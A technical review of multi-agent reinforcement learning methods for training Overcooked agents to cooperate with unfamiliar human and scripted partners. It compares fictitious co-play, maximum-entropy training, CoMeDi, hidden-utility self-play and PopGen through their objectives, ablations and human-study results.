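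Agents still have these faults. In comments collected for *CooT* (2025), which presents a method for adapting to a partner during play, several people complained that an agent had blocked their path. One wrote that it "wouldn't back down", though it learned to over time. The comments don't show how often this happened or how long a person had to wait.

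## Fictitious co-play: training against frozen partners

The agents in the 2019 population probably became similar because they kept training with one another. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind avoided this by training the partners separately and freezing them before the final agent trained with them. They called the method fictitious co-play, after fictitious self-play, in which an agent for a competitive game trains against past versions of its opponents. Several later methods keep this two-stage design and change only how they produce the partners.

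### The two stages

In the first stage, the researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the network, but this difference can lead them to settle on different conventions.

Each run lasts a billion steps and saves a frozen copy of the agent, called a checkpoint, every ten million steps. The researchers keep three of these: the untrained network from the start of the run, the copy that earns closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent. These checkpoints have different levels of skill and require no extra training, since the run produces them anyway.

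In the second stage, a new agent plays with partners drawn at random from the resulting 96, and only the new agent learns. Its objective is the average

(1/96) · Σ_i Σ_c J(π, π_{i,c}),

where i runs over the 32 seeds and c over the three checkpoints. This makes it an approximate best response to the whole set, and its network has a memory to help it tell the partners apart.

### How much the checkpoints add

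Strouse and colleagues compared the fictitious co-play agent with three others that used the same learning algorithm and network: a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that learned together, and an agent trained with one cloned model of human play. The held-out partners were a second cloned model, 60 self-play agents from new seeds, and untrained networks. The fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups with all of them. With the cloned model, it outperformed even the agent that had trained with a similar clone.

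The cloned model is a fairer test of fictitious co-play than the self-play and untrained partners, which somewhat favour the method. A third of the 60 self-play agents were untrained and another third were half-trained, like the partners the fictitious co-play agent had trained with.

The researchers then removed the early and middle checkpoints, leaving 32 fully trained partners. In another version, they also varied the partners' network design. The table gives the average number of soups per 540-step game across the five standard layouts.

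| Held-out partner | All checkpoints | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 60 self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

With the cloned model, the agent delivers less than half as many soups if its training partners don't include earlier checkpoints. Adding seeds helps much less. With all three checkpoints, four seeds (12 partners) give 8.4 soups, 32 give 10.6 and 128 give 10.8. So an agent trained with 12 partners of mixed ability did far better than one trained with 32 competent ones.

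This is weak evidence against the idea that clashing conventions are the main problem. The 32 finished partners presumably had a fair range of conventions, but practice with them was not enough. Much of the benefit seems to come from playing with partners who do the job badly or not at all. However, weak partners also leave the kitchen in unusual states, and these results can't separate the effect of seeing those states from the effect of having a partner who contributes little.

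### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues next recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, with agents from every training method, and earned ten cents per soup. After every two games, they rated which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < .001 for each comparison). In each layout, these teams did at least as well as the others. The version without early checkpoints was again clearly worse (p < .001).

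People also preferred the agent to the self-play agent (p < .001), the population-trained agent (p = .011) and the agent trained with a cloned human (p = .047), though the last result was only narrowly significant. They preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one (p = .003) even though the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered, so people notice something in a partner that the score does not measure.

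The recordings suggest two reasons for the extra soups. In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent split its use of them about 55% to 45%, close to what people did. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot, the habit that had left Carroll's self-play agents waiting beside the wrong one. The fictitious co-play agent also spent more of the game moving than the others did in four of the five layouts, so it probably got stuck less often.

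The study shows that an agent can learn to work with people without human data. It doesn't show that human data is useless, because the clone-trained agent learned from a single model built on half of the five games recorded for each layout. Knott and colleagues had already found that 20 clones make better training partners than one. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

### Half-trained agents and beginners

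The checkpoints are meant to represent less skilled partners. Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, compared such checkpoints with people in Overcooked and found that the checkpoints do not represent human skill levels. Self-play agents learn in a different pattern from people, and a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a less skilled person.

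This is expected from how the method picks the checkpoints. A beginner has usually read the instructions, so they know that soup belongs at the serving counter but are slow to get it there, whereas an untrained network has no goal. The middle checkpoint is the one that earns half the final reward when paired with a copy of itself, and a pair can lose half its reward in many ways that no person would. People also stand still a lot, but if *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* is right about the speed of the recorded games, that doesn't indicate an early stage of learning.

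The mismatch may not matter much for training. A partner unlike any real person can still teach an agent to take over neglected work, and the comparison with real people shows that the early checkpoints helped. The mismatch matters more for testing. The 8.6 soups with untrained networks show that the agent copes with a partner who contributes almost nothing, but they are weak evidence of how it would do with a beginner who is trying to help. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also uses past checkpoints in its tests to simulate partners of varying skill, so the same caution applies to its scores.

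### Why the agent becomes a follower

When two agents learn together, one can benefit from not adapting. If it keeps travelling clockwise, its partner loses reward by going anticlockwise and gradually learns to go clockwise too. A frozen partner cannot learn this. It also never had a reason to learn to switch direction within a game, because it trained only with copies of itself.

The new agent can earn more with a clockwise partner only by going clockwise. This is true even if the partner's convention is the worse of two, because holding out for the better one seldom if ever gets the partner to switch during a billion steps of training. The agent is therefore right to learn to defer to these partners, and Strouse and colleagues present this as an advantage because it prepares the agent to follow a person's lead. But an agent that defers earns less reward with a person who would gladly have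 switched to the better convention, and researchers later tried to train agents that lead as well as follow.

"Follower" is only a rough description, however. An untrained partner gives no lead, so the agent has to do most of the cooking itself. An agent that learns to match its partner's conventions can also still be bad at stepping aside. When other researchers rebuilt the method with 12 seeds, people complained that in Coordination Ring the agent would take a plate, wait beside the pot and not make way.

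### From leading method to baseline

Fictitious co-play did not lead for long. Later in 2021, Zhao and colleagues published maximum-entropy population training, which keeps the checkpoints but pays the partners to differ from one another. Let π̄(a | s) be the average probability that members of the population give to action a in state s. Each member then learns from the reward

R − α · log π̄(a | s),

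where α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose four members out of five always turn left at some corner and the fifth always turns right. Before multiplying by α, turning left earns a bonus of about 0.2 and turning right about 1.6. In the second stage, the final agent also meets the partners it does worst with more often.

With a cloned human partner, this method beat fictitious co-play in all five layouts, though it used five seeds and fictitious co-play used ten. But the bonus rewards unusual actions, which don't necessarily form a different convention. For example, one of the resulting cooks dropped an onion in a random spot. Others have since tried to get different conventions directly by choosing incompatible ones.

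In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues rebuilt fictitious co-play and maximum-entropy training with the same number of partners and more careful tuning. Maximum-entropy training kept a clear lead only in Counter Circuit, with about 110 points against 94. Their version of fictitious co-play scored between 1.5 and 2.4 times the best result previously published for any method with the same cloned partners. A new method's lead over fictitious co-play may therefore depend as much on how well the baseline was tuned as on the method.

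Even so, fictitious co-play mostly does poorly in later comparisons. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* reports 66 points for fictitious co-play and 106 for its own method in Counter Circuit, with partners that neither had trained with. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues found that in their harder kitchens, a fictitious co-play agent scored well below self-play agents even when paired with a copy of itself. They point out that their population was small and that an agent trained this way has never met a partner like itself. Two followers, each waiting for the other to lead, would do badly for the same reason as the two copies of agent C in the invented table. None of the other methods they tried solved those kitchens either. By 2026, researchers had partly shifted their attention from the partners to the kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity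 to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varies both in training, and its agents outscored existing methods in cross-play on the five original layouts.

### The cook who only uses tomatoes

Strouse and colleagues warned that their method might produce poor partners if people approach a task differently from what its reward function encourages. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen, Distant Tomato, where this happens. Three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, but a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 steps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onions earn more over a whole game.

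A person may still prefer tomatoes. If a partner will use nothing else, the agent does best by helping with tomato soup. The agent trained by fictitious co-play instead puts onions into pots that already contain tomatoes, which makes the soup worthless and wastes the partner's walk to fetch the tomatoes.

The agent fails because it has never trained with a tomato cook, and adding more seeds would probably not have helped. Random seeds produce variety when several solutions yield similar rewards, such as going either way around a ring. Onions yield more reward than tomatoes, so runs that learn the task well tend to settle on onions. Self-play can get stuck on an inferior solution and produce a tomato cook by chance, but every partner in Yu's pool settled on onion soup. The checkpoints don't supply tomato cooks either, because a half-trained onion cook is a worse onion cook, and an untrained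 network that picks up a tomato has no tendency to pick up another.

The entropy bonus is too small to change this. Yu and colleagues used 12 seeds and an α of 0.01. A member that always did what none of the others did would earn a bonus of about 0.025 points per step, or 10 points over a 400-step game, which is half the value of one soup. The bonus therefore can't offset a preference that loses more than 10 points per game.

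They measured the loss in performance with scripted cooks. One always tries to put tomatoes in a pot and wanders about when it can't. Another does this half the time and tries to deliver soup the other half. Neither script was in any agent's training pool.

| Training method | Cook who only places tomatoes | Cook who places tomatoes and delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 15.6 | 177.9 |
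| Maximum-entropy training | 20.1 | 180.4 |
| Biased-reward partners | 277.9 | 234.6 |

With the first cook, an agent trained by fictitious co-play averages less than one soup per game, while an agent trained with biased-reward partners averages almost 14, for a score of 278. The best possible score with this cook is therefore at least that high, and nearly all of the fictitious co-play agent's loss was avoidable.

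### Partners with rewards of their own

The repair, which Yu and colleagues call hidden-utility self-play, changes the first stage. They train two cooks together, one of which wants soups delivered as usual. The other has a private reward,

R_w(s, a, b) = w₁φ₁(s, a, b) + … + w_mφ_m(s, a, b),

where each φ records whether a certain event has just happened, such as someone putting a tomato in a pot, and each w is a weight drawn at random from a short list. In Distant Tomato, placing a tomato can be worth −10, 0 or 10, and so can placing an onion. A draw that gives tomatoes 10 and onions −10 will tend to produce a cook who fills the pots with tomatoes whatever this does to the score.

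The researchers train 36 of these biased cooks and keep the 18 that differ most in how often they cause each event. They then add 18 checkpoints from maximum-entropy training. The final agent trains with the resulting 36 partners, as in fictitious co-play. It doesn't see their private rewards, so it has to infer what each partner is trying to do from its behaviour.

As with Knott's planners, more partners did not make the agent better. When the researchers kept all 36 biased cooks instead of discarding near-duplicates, the agent's score with a cloned human in Counter Circuit fell from 107 to 80 in one starting position and to 89 in the other.

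A theorem supports the approach by showing that, for any policy that depends only on the current state, some private reward makes that policy an equilibrium choice beside a partner who wants soups. The proof constructs a reward that assigns higher values to the actions the policy takes more often. The theorem covers every kind of stubborn cook, but not partners who remember what the agent did and change their convention in response. It also doesn't guarantee that random weights on a dozen or so events will produce the cook one needs. Someone has to choose those events, and here the list included placing tomatoes, so the researchers had anticipated the scripted tomato cook's kind of preference even though the cook was new to the agent.

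Extra rewards may also explain part of the jump from 15.6 to 277.9. In the second stage in Distant Tomato, agents earned 10 points for fetching a tomato for a pot that contained only tomatoes, provided the partner wasn't already holding one. They lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These rewards applied whichever partners the agent trained with, but an agent whose partners rarely start a tomato soup can seldom earn the 10 points without first losing the 15. Yu and colleagues compared different pools of partners only in onion kitchens, so it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from the biased cooks alone.

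Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, 12 in each of five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents. Those in Distant Tomato generally agreed that the agent trained with biased cooks was the best partner. The volunteers then played for the highest score they could get. In these games, that agent correctly added tomatoes to a part-filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average, and the other agents never did.

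The agent trained with biased cooks scored no better in Distant Tomato, however. It averaged 332 and 306 in the two starting positions, against 351 and 321 for fictitious co-play, though scores varied too much between games for these differences to mean much. Onions are the better choice in this kitchen, and a person who wants points can go along with an agent that insists on onions. Training with biased cooks raises the score here when the person won't give up the tomatoes.

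## Training against conventions chosen to be incompatible

Yu and colleagues had to choose which events to reward. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), is meant to produce partners with different conventions without that choice, using only the team reward. It trains partners one at a time and rewards each new one for scoring badly when paired with those already trained.

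The reward is a better guide than the partners' actions to whether two partners differ in a way that matters. The entropy bonus counts two cooks as different if they walk different routes to the pot, even when they divide the work in the same way. That difference doesn't matter to a partner if either cook can replace the other without changing the score.

The first convention, π₁, comes from ordinary self-play. Each later one is trained to maximize

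J(π_n, π_n) − α · J(π_n, π*),

where π* is the earlier convention that scores best with π_n, and α sets how heavily that score counts against it.

To see where this comes from, suppose an agent could always pick the best-suited convention from its set for whatever partner it met. If a share p of those partners follow π_n, adding π_n to the set raises the agent's expected score by at least

p · [J(π_n, π_n) − J(π_n, π*)].

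With α = 1, the objective is the part in brackets. Training leaves out p, so it gives the same credit to a convention that many people use and one that nobody would use.

Sarkar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. They earn a reward S if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left. They earn a different reward, G, if each plays a specific sequence. With three choices each, random play earns S in one game out of 4 and G in one out of 64, so early in training self-play favours S unless G is more than 16 times as large.

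Once the first convention earns S, a second one that also earns S gets S − S = 0 under the objective with α = 1, while one that earns G gets G − 0 = G. In ten runs, the second convention consistently settled on G. When the researchers rewarded different actions instead, both conventions almost always settled on S, because many sequences earn it.

### A new convention that is only bad faith

Agents in a kitchen can tell who their partner is, unlike those in Blind Bandits, so an agent can deliberately score badly with strangers. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that opens with a signal they call a handshake, putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of that cook picks the plate up, and the two then work normally. If the plate stays where it is, the partner is a stranger, and the first cook stops working.

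This cook scores well with a copy of itself and very badly with everyone else, as a cook following a new convention would, but it may divide the work exactly as an existing convention does. Hardly any real partner would behave this way, so its p is close to zero, but the objective does not include p.

The remedy is mixed-play. At every step up to a random moment in the game, each cook's action comes from either the new policy or π*, chosen at random. None of this opening counts. From then on, the new policy controls both cooks and learns from the reward they earn. If J_M is the expected reward after the switch, the full objective is

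J(π_n, π_n) − α · J(π_n, π*) + β · J_M(π_n, π*).

The cook can no longer conclude from an untouched plate that its partner is a stranger, because the game may be about to continue with a copy of itself as the partner. If that happened, stopping work would lose reward that counts in the cook's favour.

Here is an invented example from the ring-shaped kitchen, where the existing convention is to travel clockwise. The last two columns use α = 0.5 and β = 1.

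| Candidate | With its copy | With the clockwise cook | After a mixed start | Objective without mixed-play | Objective with mixed-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Clockwise, sabotages strangers | 198 | 0 | 25 | 198 | 223 |
| Anticlockwise | 200 | 10 | 95 | 195 | 290 |

Without mixed-play, the saboteur narrowly beats the anticlockwise cook, whose convention is genuinely different. With mixed-play, the anticlockwise cook wins easily. But the saboteur still beats the honest clockwise cook, so if anticlockwise travel were impossible, training would favour sabotage until β rose above about 1.3. Whether mixed-play penalises sabotage enough therefore depends on the weights and the kitchen.

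Sarkar and colleagues tested several weights in Balance Beam, a two-turn game on a line of five positions. Both players must move one or two places each turn. They gain a point for landing together and lose a little for landing apart, so a perfect score is 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The first convention scored 1.37 with a scripted partner who breaks ties by going right, but only 0.38 with one who breaks them by going left, so a useful second convention would suit the partner who goes left.

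| Weight β | With its copy | With the first convention | Games with the first convention where someone steps off | With the left-goer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Stepping off the line is clearly sabotage, and even the smallest mixed-play weight stopped it. The largest weight was too large, because the second convention then played perfectly with the first in 24% of games, which suggests it had become partly redundant. Choosing the better of the two conventions for each scripted partner averages 1.38 at β = 0.5, compared with 1.25 without mixed-play and 0.88 for the first convention alone.

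The method assumes that two copies lose something by repeating a handshake. Otherwise, they can identify each other again at any moment, resume work after the switch, and still sabotage strangers. Training is also slow, because each new partner has to play with all the earlier ones to find π*. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) speeds it up by simulating games with a learned model of the kitchen. It also drops the mixed opening and instead starts some self-play games from positions that a cook had reached with a stranger. This prevented sabotage too, so the method seems to work because of those starting positions.

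### The study with 25 people

For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions per layout and then trained one agent to know them all. Unlike fictitious co-play, this last stage does not train a best response to the partners. The agent π̂ maximizes

J(π̂, π̂) + (λ/8) · Σ_i E[log π̂(a | s)],

where the situations s and actions a in the i-th term come from games between two copies of convention i. So the agent learns to play well with itself and to imitate what each convention does beside a willing copy. It never practises with the eight partners, and it has no memory, so it has to judge from the current situation which convention applies.

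The researchers recruited 25 people through Prolific. Each played two 40-second games with each of four agents in Cramped Room, and then did the same in Coordination Ring. The scores are the average number of soups.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| Eight conventions chosen for different actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |
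| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent beat each of the other agents (p < .001). Mixed-play accounts for most of its lead there, but for a smaller share in Cramped Room, where the two players have less to agree on. People complained that the self-play agent stood in their way, while one wrote that the CoMeDi agent adapted "like he can see into the future".

Conventions may not explain all of the CoMeDi agent's lead. When each agent was paired with a copy of itself in Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent delivered 5.36 soups and the self-play agent 3.47, so the CoMeDi agent was also better at the task itself.

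Sarkar and colleagues also report that their agent surpassed human-level performance, because people averaged fewer soups with an expert human (3.25) than with the agent. This claim is weaker because the expert played in person with eight other people, who had already practised with all the agents, and the difference was barely significant (p = .045).

A simulated test is more relevant to fixed partners. The researchers paired their agents with two frozen agents of the kinds Carroll and colleagues had trained in 2019, one from a population and one trained with a model of human play. Across the five layouts, the CoMeDi agent had the highest score in eight of the ten pairings. The largest exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where it delivered 2.94 soups with the partner trained with the human model, while the self-play agent delivered 4.52 with the same partner. The researchers think the self-play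 agent's convention happened to match its partner's.

### Nobody kept to one convention

To find out which conventions people used, Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to assign situations to the eight conventions. They applied it to 5,000 situations from the Coordination Ring games with the CoMeDi agent. In 2,349 of these, the classifier gave one convention a probability above 50%. It assigned half of those to the first convention (the one from plain self-play), a quarter to the third and 15% to the eighth.

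Twenty people followed the first convention most often, three the eighth and two the third. But no one followed the same convention throughout. One player matched the eighth convention in 65% of situations and the first in 27%.

A few classifier errors would be enough to explain why no player appeared perfectly consistent. Both cooks also shape every situation, and this agent sometimes changed convention by itself. One person complained that it would break the flow they had established, which the researchers attributed to its lack of memory. Some of the apparent switching may therefore have come from the agent.

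The self-play agent plays only the self-play convention, so it should have suited most people if 20 of the 25 mostly followed that convention, yet it had the lowest score. Skill may explain part of this. The rest probably comes from moments when people departed from the convention, such as by going the other way round or stopping in a corridor.

A person is seldom a perfectly fixed partner, so the agent has to identify the right convention and also act sensibly when the person departs from it, without treating every departure as a change of convention. Mixed-play may help as a side effect, because it trains the policy for each convention from positions that two players following that convention would never reach.

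In Cramped Room, some agents picked up an onion and waited for the person to fetch a plate. If the person didn't, the agent stood still. It could easily have put the onion down and fetched the plate itself, but it had no example to imitate, because that situation had never arisen when a convention played with its copy.

### Weaker results in 2026

Later comparisons are less favourable to CoMeDi. In a kitchen used by Teiletche and colleagues, a CoMeDi agent averaged 313 points with partners from its own population and 86 with scripted cooks, which still ranked second among five methods. Sriraman and colleagues found that CoMeDi scored below fictitious co-play with fixed partners in all three of their games. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people scored significantly lower with CoMeDi than with the paper's own method.

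The choice of test partners partly explains this. Teiletche and colleagues reward each step of the job, so two cooks who only load pots earn a little together but never deliver a soup. CoMeDi subtracts only part of the score with earlier conventions, so even a duplicate of a convention that delivers many soups can do better on its objective than these cooks. The objective therefore gives little reward for producing a cook who only loads pots, and favours partners who can complete the job with a copy of themselves. An agent that imitates them gets little practice at doing the share of a partner who will not adapt, and a scripted cook will not help it as a person might.

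The result with 73 people rather than scripted partners doesn't contradict the 2023 study. It shows that a newer method, trained across many kitchens, does better with people. Sarkar and colleagues had compared CoMeDi with self-play and with partners chosen for different actions, but not with fictitious co-play.

Sriraman's result is harder to attribute to the test partners, since each follows a complete convention of the kind CoMeDi is meant to find. The researchers also replaced the imitation stage with a best response to the same sort of population, using a network with memory. This helped in a game where two players must meet at a landmark, made little difference in a matching game and gave mixed results in an assembly task. The best response still did worse than fictitious co-play in every version of all three games. Imitation therefore explains some of the shortfall, but probably not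 all of it.

The remaining possible cause is the set of conventions itself. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) constructs a game in which players meet in one of four corners, and an agent needs a training partner for each corner. LIPO and BRDiv, two related methods that minimize cross-play, score four partners who use only two of the corners higher than four who cover them all, whatever the weight on cross-play. CoMeDi may avoid this mistake because it adds partners one by one, whereas LIPO trains them all at once. But CoMeDi's objective also trades a partner's own score against its incompatibility with others, which does not guarantee that the set includes every convention a partner might use.

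## Scripted cooks who do only half of the job

A set of conventions can cover every way for two cooks who each do the whole job to share a kitchen, and still leave out a cook who only ever does part of it. In October 2026, Teiletche and colleagues tested agents with four such partial cooks, which the researchers had scripted before the experiment. None of the agents had trained with these cooks.

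The kitchen is a single large room where either cook can do any step. Once the onions are in the pot, someone also has to start the cooking. Since each completed step earns some reward, the cooks can score above zero without serving a soup.

| Cook | What it does | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fill only | Fetches onions and loads the pot | Start the pot, fetch a dish and serve |
| Fill and start | Loads the pot and starts it | Fetch a dish and serve |
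| Fetch and serve | Fetches a dish and delivers soup | Fetch onions, load the pot and start it |
| Wait and serve | Waits at the pot until the soup is cooked, then serves | Do the same, and leave the cook room at the pot |

With these cooks, the agent has to do the half of the job that its partner leaves undone. If it duplicates its partner's half, it delivers nothing, however well it does that half. In the test for a partner who has stopped playing, by contrast, the agent should take over everything.

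The researchers compared five agents. Four trained with frozen partners, and the CoMeDi agent trained by imitating them. The "self-play" agent trained with four finished self-play agents rather than with copies of itself, so it is a version of fictitious co-play without the earlier checkpoints. The fictitious co-play agent trained with three checkpoints from each of four runs. The PopGen agent, named after the researchers' own method, trained with partners that a language model wrote as programs.

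### The score with the worst partner

An average over four cooks can hide a complete failure with one of them, so the researchers also report each agent's score with its worst partner:

W(π) = min over π' of J(π, π'),

where π' ranges over the four scripted cooks. They find the minimum separately for each of five training runs and then average. The last row below gives the result with its standard deviation, and the other rows give the average score with each cook.

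| Partner | PopGen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill only | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Fill and start | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
| Fetch and serve | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Wait and serve | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |
| Worst partner | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 2.3 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

The PopGen agent has the highest worst-partner score, but its standard deviation is larger than its average. Assuming no step carries a penalty, scores can't fall below zero, so some runs must have scored far higher than others. For example, two runs at 78 and three at zero would give the same average and a standard deviation of about 43.

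With five runs, the standard error is 44.6/√5, or about 20, and PopGen's lead over CoMeDi is also 20. Chance could easily produce a lead of one standard error, so the result doesn't show that PopGen reliably beats CoMeDi with the worst partner.

It does show that PopGen can produce an agent that copes with all four cooks. If five scores x are never negative, the highest is at least Σx²/Σx. Here the average gives Σx = 156 and the standard deviation gives Σx² ≈ 12,800, so at least one run scored about 82 or more with its worst cook. CoMeDi's scores vary so little between runs that none can have come close to that PopGen run's score.

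CoMeDi's worst-partner score of 11.2 is also less impressive than it looks. Its worst partner is the cook who only fills the pot, and with that cook the self-play and fictitious co-play agents earn 12 points without serving any soup. Those points presumably come from the onions the partner loads. The self-play agent's worst partners are the two serving cooks, who earn nothing until someone else loads the pot. An agent with a worst-partner score of 0 and another with a score of 11 can therefore have failed in the same way.

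*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines a second measure that avoids this problem. It uses the largest regret instead of the lowest score, with regret measured here from the best possible score with each partner. Nobody has published the best possible scores for the four cooks, but the highest score in each row of the table gives a lower bound. CoMeDi earned 81 points with the cook who fills and starts, at least 260 below the best possible score. With the cook who only fills, it fell at least 25 points short. By these bounds, the cook who fills and starts is its worst partner.

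### What the agents did beside each cook

Teiletche and colleagues counted how often each agent completed each step, averaged over 50 games. These are the counts beside two of the cooks.

| Agent | Fill only: dishes fetched | Fill only: pots started | Fill only: soups served | Fetch and serve: onions loaded | Fetch and serve: pots started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 2.34 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 5.18 | 4.85 |
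| Self-play | 22.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.24 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| CoMeDi | 1.89 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 12.83 | 4.16 |

When paired with the cook who only fills the pot, the self-play agent fetches a dish about 22 times a game, presumably putting each one down before taking the next. It serves no soup because neither cook ever starts the pot. When its partner also starts the pot, the agent serves 5.55 soups. The agent can therefore plate and deliver soup, and the only step missing with the first cook is the single press that starts a full pot.

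The self-play agent does almost nothing when paired with the cook who fetches a dish and serves. It picks up a dish once in 20 games and never loads an onion. Its partner is ready to deliver soup, but the pot stays empty and the score is zero. The counts are the same when the agent is paired with the cook who waits at the pot.

The PopGen agent switches roles to suit its partner. It serves 8.14 soups with the cook who fills and starts the pots, and it loads onions with the cooks who serve. CoMeDi's agent favors the opposite role from the self-play agent. It loads plenty of onions for the serving cooks but delivers only 1.91 soups when its partner does the loading.

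The counts may also explain why CoMeDi's agent does better with the serving cooks. It loads about three onions for every pot it starts, as the standard recipe requires. The PopGen agent is also right to load onions, since its partner never adds any, but it loads only 5.18 for the 4.85 pots it starts, barely more than one per pot. If a one-onion soup is worth less than a full one, or nothing, this would explain much of the difference between its 53 points and the CoMeDi agent's 141.

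### Training partners who all fetched onions

To find the cause, Teiletche and colleagues paired each of 20 self-play partners with a copy of itself and recorded what the pairs did. On average, fetching an onion made up 44% of the steps they completed, putting one in the pot 36%, fetching a dish 10%, starting the pot 6% and scooping soup into a dish 3%. Serving rounded to 0% for all 20 partners.

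An agent that trains with partners who fetch and load the onions earns more by plating and serving, so it has no reason to fetch onions itself. When it then meets a cook who only serves, both try to serve and neither fetches onions.

The cause is the same as with the tomato cook in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, and earlier checkpoints don't help here either. The training partners in the tomato cook's kitchen had found the more rewarding recipe, but the pairs in the large room seem to have got no further than an early part of the task, perhaps because loading onions earns a quick reward and delivery takes many more steps.

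This makes the comparison a weak test of self-play populations in general. Gessler's self-play agents, for example, delivered plenty of soup with their own partners. The agent might have learned more from a population of competent cooks, although two competent cooks can also settle on a fixed division of labour.

Some agents may not even have learned to work with their training partners. Eight of the 20 self-play partners never started a pot, to the nearest percent, so an agent paired with them had to do it. Yet the self-play agent started no pots with any of the scripted cooks. It averaged 134 points with its training partners, with a standard deviation of 151 across runs, which suggests that in some runs it did badly even with them.

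Teiletche and colleagues also describe a collapse in a simpler game, where two players must meet at any one of four equally good landmarks. Their populations of four covered 2.8 landmarks on average. But four partners who each picked a landmark at random would cover

4 · (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7,

so these populations were about as varied as luck allows. More random seeds should fix the gap in that game. They would do much less in the kitchen, where all 20 partners favoured the same half of the job.

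### Writing the partners as programs

PopGen starts from written descriptions of how someone might play, rather than relying on training to produce a cook who leaves the onions alone. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, is given a description of the game and generates behaviours such as an "onion-to-pot master". It generates about twice as many as needed and attaches a probability to each, which encourages less obvious ones. A further prompt then has the model merge the candidates and keep the best.

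Comparing descriptions, unlike the entropy bonus, largely ignores differences in route. The researchers turn each description into a vector of length one, e_k, that represents its meaning. They measure a population's variety by averaging the distance √(2(1 − e_k · e_l)) between pairs of vectors. Rewarding variety alone would encourage nonsense, so they also have a language model grade the descriptions for realism, relevance to the game and specificity.

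Next, the language model turns each description into a Python function that picks the cook's actions. The researchers run this function in the kitchen with a fixed planner as the cook's partner. A model that reads images as well as text examines each game and judges whether the cook behaved as described. If too few games pass, another model diagnoses the fault and the language model rewrites the code. After at most five attempts, PopGen keeps the version that passed most often.

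This check matters because the first attempt is often wrong. In Overcooked, the initial programs behaved as described in 41% of games from new starting positions, and the final ones in 63%. A trained agent therefore still meets a fair number of cooks who don't behave as described.

The earlier *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) also starts with descriptions, but it turns each one into a reward function and trains a partner to maximize it. Teiletche and colleagues gave both approaches the same descriptions. In Overcooked, the partners trained on rewards behaved as described in only 41% of games, and agents that trained with them scored lower in all four games tested. Writing a program took about 8 seconds on average, while training a partner took 48 minutes.

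### Meeting the difficult partners more often

The final agent has a memory and trains with four of these frozen programs. To favour difficult partners, the researchers use the scheme from Zhao and colleagues. Each partner gets a rank r, from 1 for the one with the highest score to K for the lowest, and PopGen draws partner k with probability

p_k = r_k / (r_1 + … + r_K).

With four partners, the easiest appears in 10% of games and the hardest in 40%.

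Villin and colleagues provide better evidence for this idea. They kept the training partners the same and changed only how often each appeared. In a version of Overcooked with tomato soup, an agent that met every partner equally often averaged 151 points with unfamiliar partners and 34 with its worst one. When training continually shifted towards the partners with the lowest scores, the scores rose to 196 and 66. An agent trained only with copies of itself scored 117 and 7. These results come from only three training runs per method.

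The risk is that the agent spends its time on partners who can't teach it anything. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Villin and colleagues found that an agent trained to raise its lowest score was mostly paired with a player who always defected, and never learned how to respond to one who cooperated. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) chooses partners evenly from its pool for a similar reason. Some losses are unavoidable, and practising with the partners who cause them could stop the agent from learning. PopGen's ranking uses the raw score, so a slow but otherwise unremarkable cook could take up 40% of the games. The other three cooks would still appear in the remaining 60%, which limits the problem.

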